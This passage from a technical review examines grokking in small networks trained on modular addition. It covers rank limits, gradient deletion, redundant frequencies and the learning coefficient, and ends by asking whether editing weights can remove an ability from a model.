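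The factorised control, a product without a rank limit, is needed because writing a matrix as a product changes training even when the rank is free. Weight decay on A and B penalises the sum of the singular values of W, and updates to A and B move W differently from updates to W itself. In the transformer, factorising delayed grokking. In the network without attention, it brought the onset forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667, and adding a rank limit of 32 then delayed the onset to step 4,133. The rank limit therefore made grokking about two and a half times slower. Without the control, it would seem to make grokking three times faster, because the only comparison would be with the ordinary network.

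Mehendale and Chopra also pushed the attention-free network towards low rank without factorising it, by penalising the sum of the singular values. With the penalty, the effective rank at step 11,500 was 78.5 instead of 116, and grokking was delayed by 3,500 steps. A penalty three times as strong prevented the network from learning at all.

### Why training can miss a compact solution

A network may need more directions to find a solution than to store it. At the start of training, its frequencies aren't fixed. A random embedding without a rank limit can represent all 48 waves over the residues modulo 97. A random embedding of rank 8 captures on average only about 8% (8/97) of the energy of any one wave, and one of rank 32 captures 33%. Training then has to turn these few directions into matching pairs of cosines and sines.

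The network also has to fit its training pairs before it generalises, and memorising takes up more directions than the rule does. In the run with λ = 1 that never grokked, keeping the outputs within 10% required 31 directions of the embedding at step 5,000. A limit of 8, 16 or 24 directions would therefore constrain the memorising stage as well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes surplus frequencies during grokking and leaves a clean set of waves.

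This explanation is an inference, because the experiments with limited rank don't show what goes wrong inside the failed runs. One could test it by starting a rank-8 embedding in the eight directions that a finished network uses. If the new network learned quickly, the difficulty would lie in finding the directions. Results from Minegishi and colleagues make this plausible. Their subnetworks learned with almost no delay after losing 70% of their weights, but only when the choice of which weights to keep came from a network that had already generalised.

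One run grokked with the MLP input matrix limited to 8 directions, although the usual solution needs about 13. So a finished network can have more directions than the task requires.

### Deleting part of the gradient

Xu tested alternative routes more directly in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, by changing the gradient at every training step. The columns of a matrix B hold the main directions of the training path. Xu split the gradient g into a part along these directions and a remainder, and removed a fraction f of the remainder:

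g(new) = g − f · g⊥, where g⊥ = g − B(Bᵀg).

All the runs in the next table used seed 42 and λ = 1. Each figure is the average step at which the tasks grokked.

| Share of the remainder deleted | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,050 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 2% | 21,050 | 36,200 |
| 3% | 23,400 | 32,500 |
| 5% | 36,900 | 32,000 |
| 7% | 42,500 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | Not within 50,000 | Not within 60,000 |
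| 50% | 36,850 | No result given |

Xu interprets the failures from 10% upwards as a sharp threshold beyond which the network can't get past memorising. On this view, the network recovers at 50% because deleting half changes training so much that another way to generalise becomes available, whereas smaller deletions only block the usual one. Xu argues that surplus weights supply these alternatives, and that a third task uses up the surplus.

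The threshold may only reflect how long Xu trained the networks. Deleting 7% delayed grokking by about 4,000 steps per percentage point, with either two or three tasks. At that rate, networks with 10% deleted would grok at about step 55,000 with two tasks and step 62,000 with three, in both cases just after training stopped. The failures therefore don't show that the networks could never grok.

This doesn't explain the recovery at 50%, but that recovery rests on a single run. Its two tasks grokked at steps 36,900 and 36,800, almost exactly when they did with 5% deleted (37,000 and 36,800). This may be a coincidence, but a mislabelled run would look the same. Xu also describes a three-seed experiment in which apparently the same operation, at 25% strength, delayed grokking by 70–140% instead of preventing it. Seed 42 grokked at step 23,700 in that experiment, but the table lists it as failing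 to grok at 25%.

Differences between runs are also large compared with some of the delays. With three tasks, seed 42 and no deletion, addition grokked at step 25,600 in this experiment and at step 30,500 in Xu's main one. That gap of 4,900 steps is nearly as large as the average delay of 6,000 steps from a 1% deletion. It would also be surprising if such a small deletion had much effect, because AdamW divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Shrinking the whole gradient by 1% would change almost nothing, so any effect must come from a slight shift in the balance between its two parts.

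The table does not support the contrast between two and three tasks. Networks with two tasks also failed at 10%, 15% and 25%. They recovered only at 50%, and Xu gives no three-task result at that level. The two kinds of network are also nearly the same size. Testing whether surplus weights provide alternative routes would require varying the network's width while keeping the tasks the same, and repeating each deletion over several seeds.

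Xu extends the argument to pruning and predicts that removing more than about 10% of the capacity outside the main directions will sharply reduce generalisation. This is unlikely to hold in general, given the subnetworks that Minegishi and colleagues report.

The limited-rank experiments support the more modest claim that directions unnecessary in the finished network help training find a solution. They don't show that several separate routes exist.

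### Spare frequencies

Each frequency gives the network a separate estimate of the sum, so removing frequencies tests whether some of these estimates are redundant. Rangamani's recurrent network used six frequencies, each with its own pair of singular directions at the output end, so they could be deleted individually. Deleting any single frequency left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%, but deleting several had a very different effect.

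| Frequencies deleted | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9% |

Each learned frequency narrows down the answer but can't settle it alone, so the frequencies are not complete copies of the computation, and the last one left does not give perfect answers. In theory one exact wave is enough, but its margin is so narrow that very small errors in the learned weights can put the closest wrong answer ahead. The other frequencies rule out that wrong answer because it is far from the right one on their circles.

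This network can therefore lose two frequencies without giving a wrong answer, at least in the order Rangamani deleted them. The two are redundant only when measured by accuracy. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, removing any one frequency sharply raised the loss, which depends on the margin as well as on whether the answer is correct.

The number of spare frequencies varies with training. In further runs trained on 30–70% of the pairs, Rangamani found six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the unembedding was always twice that number. Sager and colleagues compared two ways of training a network on addition modulo 31, for which 15 frequencies exist. After ordinary training with Adam, it took an average of 6.7 of the strongest frequencies to recover 95% of the full accuracy, compared with 9.3 after training with a different learning rule, DFC.

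Architecture matters too, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, because one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than transformers. Networks trained on the same task can therefore have many spare frequencies or very few.

### Different weights, same function

A network's design makes some weight settings equivalent. In each attention head of Xu's transformers, a query and a key are lists of 32 numbers that affect the outputs only through their product. One can therefore multiply all the queries by any invertible 32 × 32 matrix and make the opposite change to the keys without changing the network's outputs. The same is true of the matrices that carry information through the head. Across the small network's eight heads, one can therefore fix 16,384 weights, or 5% of the total, at chosen values such as 0 and 1 and adjust the others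 to compensate.

So not every weight in these networks is strictly necessary. But an untrained network can be compressed just as much, so this compressibility isn't evidence that grokking leaves a simple solution.

Comparisons between networks trained from different seeds are more relevant evidence. Mehendale and Chopra compared their attention-free MLPs and found that the weights had little in common. The strongest frequencies were different, and the leading 60 directions of the first matrix overlapped no more than random ones would. They then took the activity of one network's hidden units, rotated it to match a second network's activity on the training pairs, and passed it to the second network's output matrix. Test accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. When the activity came from a network that had learned multiplication, the same procedure gave only 1.4%.

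Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the networks share one representation, turned in different directions, but their linear CKA scores suggest a narrower conclusion. Linear CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations differ only by a rotation. It was only 0.10 between grokked networks, below the 0.14 between two untrained ones. The networks therefore aren't rotated copies of one another, even though they compute the same answers. The rotation must line up the part of the activity that the output matrix uses, while much of the rest differs.

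### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to measure how many settings near a solution are almost as good. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^q,

and the exponent q is the learning coefficient.

With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², for example, the region is a disc with area πε, so q = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so q = ½. Each weight that has no effect lowers q by ½. In a network with N weights, q is N/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and lower if some directions are flatter.

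A counting argument connects this to compression. If acceptable settings make up a share ε^q of all possible settings, specifying one takes about q · log₂(1/ε) bits. At ε = 1/1,024, a solution with q = 100 needs about 1,000 bits, and one with q = 1,000 needs about 10,000. A lower coefficient q therefore allows a shorter description in principle.

Truncation or pruning may not find that description, because the free directions may combine weights from many matrices, as in the example of the queries and keys, where no single matrix has to have low rank. A network could therefore have a low learning coefficient and still fail every test Xu ran. Comparing the coefficient in Xu's networks just before and after grokking would show whether their solutions become simpler in a way that truncation can't detect.

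The measurement would need care, because a memorised solution can also be surrounded by many weight settings with low loss. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tested sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. It used SAM, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. On addition modulo 113, none of the 25 transformers trained with SAM alone grokked, and their average accuracy on new pairs was between 31% and 43%, depending on the settings. All five trained with weight decay grokked, although their solutions were on average at least 30 times as sharp.

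Sharpness describes only one direction, while the learning coefficient depends on all of them, so we can't tell from this experiment which networks had the lower coefficient. It does show that tolerating small weight changes is not a reliable sign of a general solution. Xu's scaling test has the opposite problem, because a network that is sensitive to one particular change may still have many equivalent weight settings elsewhere.

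### From modular addition to language models

The grokking experiments involve networks with at most a few million weights and tasks with exact rules. Yunis truncated larger networks, including a language model, and their loss stayed nearly the same with half the singular directions of almost every matrix removed. These networks evidently had unused, or at least unimportant, directions. But the loss is an average over a whole dataset, so a direction with a small singular value could matter a great deal for a rare ability and hardly affect the loss.

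According to *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, weight decay moves energy and important information from the dominant singular directions into the small ones. But in Xu's networks, the distribution of energy was nearly the same at every weight decay value.

Singular directions may also be the wrong units for a language model. Mehendale and Chopra point out that truncation by size assumes that the largest directions carry out the computation and that its parts are orthogonal. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions would violate the second assumption.

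Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoided both assumptions. They split the matrices of a language model with 67 million weights into rank-one pieces according to what each piece does. The pieces don't have to be orthogonal, and their number can exceed the rank of the matrix. The method looks for a set of pieces in which only a few matter for any one input, so that removing any combination of the others doesn't change the output.

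In one example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the sentence is "The princess lost her crown", and the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". The probability rises to 90% with only six pieces active, but this doesn't show that the rest of the network is redundant. When they switched the other pieces partly on or off in the most harmful combination, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that allowed for such combinations kept about 150 pieces, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 44%.

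The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that make different words more likely. Truncation and pruning tests have the same limitation, because they set the removed parts to zero or to their initial values without testing other combinations. A compressed network can give the right answers without being a full account of how the original network produced them.

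### Can one edit out an ability?

Xu concludes that holographic encoding matters for AI safety because engineers can't easily locate an important behaviour that is spread across all of a network's matrices, or remove it by editing a few of them. Removing a dangerous ability might then require changes throughout the network.

A lack of redundancy would make an ability easy to destroy. If rescaling the weight change by 5% reduces a network to guessing, anyone can disable it. Removing one ability while leaving the others intact is harder, and depends on whether the abilities share weights.

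Spare copies, by contrast, do make an ability harder to remove. Deleting one or two of the frequencies in Rangamani's network would not change its accuracy, and removing its ability to add would require deleting nearly all of them. These deletions were all possible at the output end of the network, where the frequencies have separate singular directions, but in the other matrices, removing one frequency also weakened others.

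Xu's own networks can also be damaged selectively. Removing one task's main gradient directions from the weights barely affected the other tasks, and removing the directions for two tasks at once, such as addition and multiplication, lowered accuracy on the third by less than one point. These edits didn't remove an ability, since a task kept most of its accuracy after losing its directions. They also changed many matrices together, so a weaker version of Xu's inference could still hold, in which selective edits are possible but have to change weights across the network.

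In these small networks, setting a task's output head to zero also stops the task completely, and it changes only one matrix and doesn't affect the other tasks. But the shared trunk would still contain the computation, so someone with access to the weights could probably recover the ability by training a new head. A test of whether an edit has removed an ability should therefore include an attempt to train it back.

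Bushnaq and colleagues' language model is a partial counterexample to Xu's inference. Removing one rank-one piece from one attention matrix changed the model's preferred word after "The princess lost" from "her" to "his". When the model had to close an angle bracket, removing two pieces lowered the probability of the right symbol from 55% to 5%, and the model favoured other closing symbols and punctuation instead. It still seemed to represent that a bracket was open, but no longer which kind. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the effects were predictable.

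These edits affect narrow habits of a model that is tiny by current standards, and choosing a pronoun is much simpler than planning a cyberattack. A broad ability may depend on thousands of components that also serve harmless purposes. That overlap would make the ability hard to edit out, whether or not the individual matrices have full rank.
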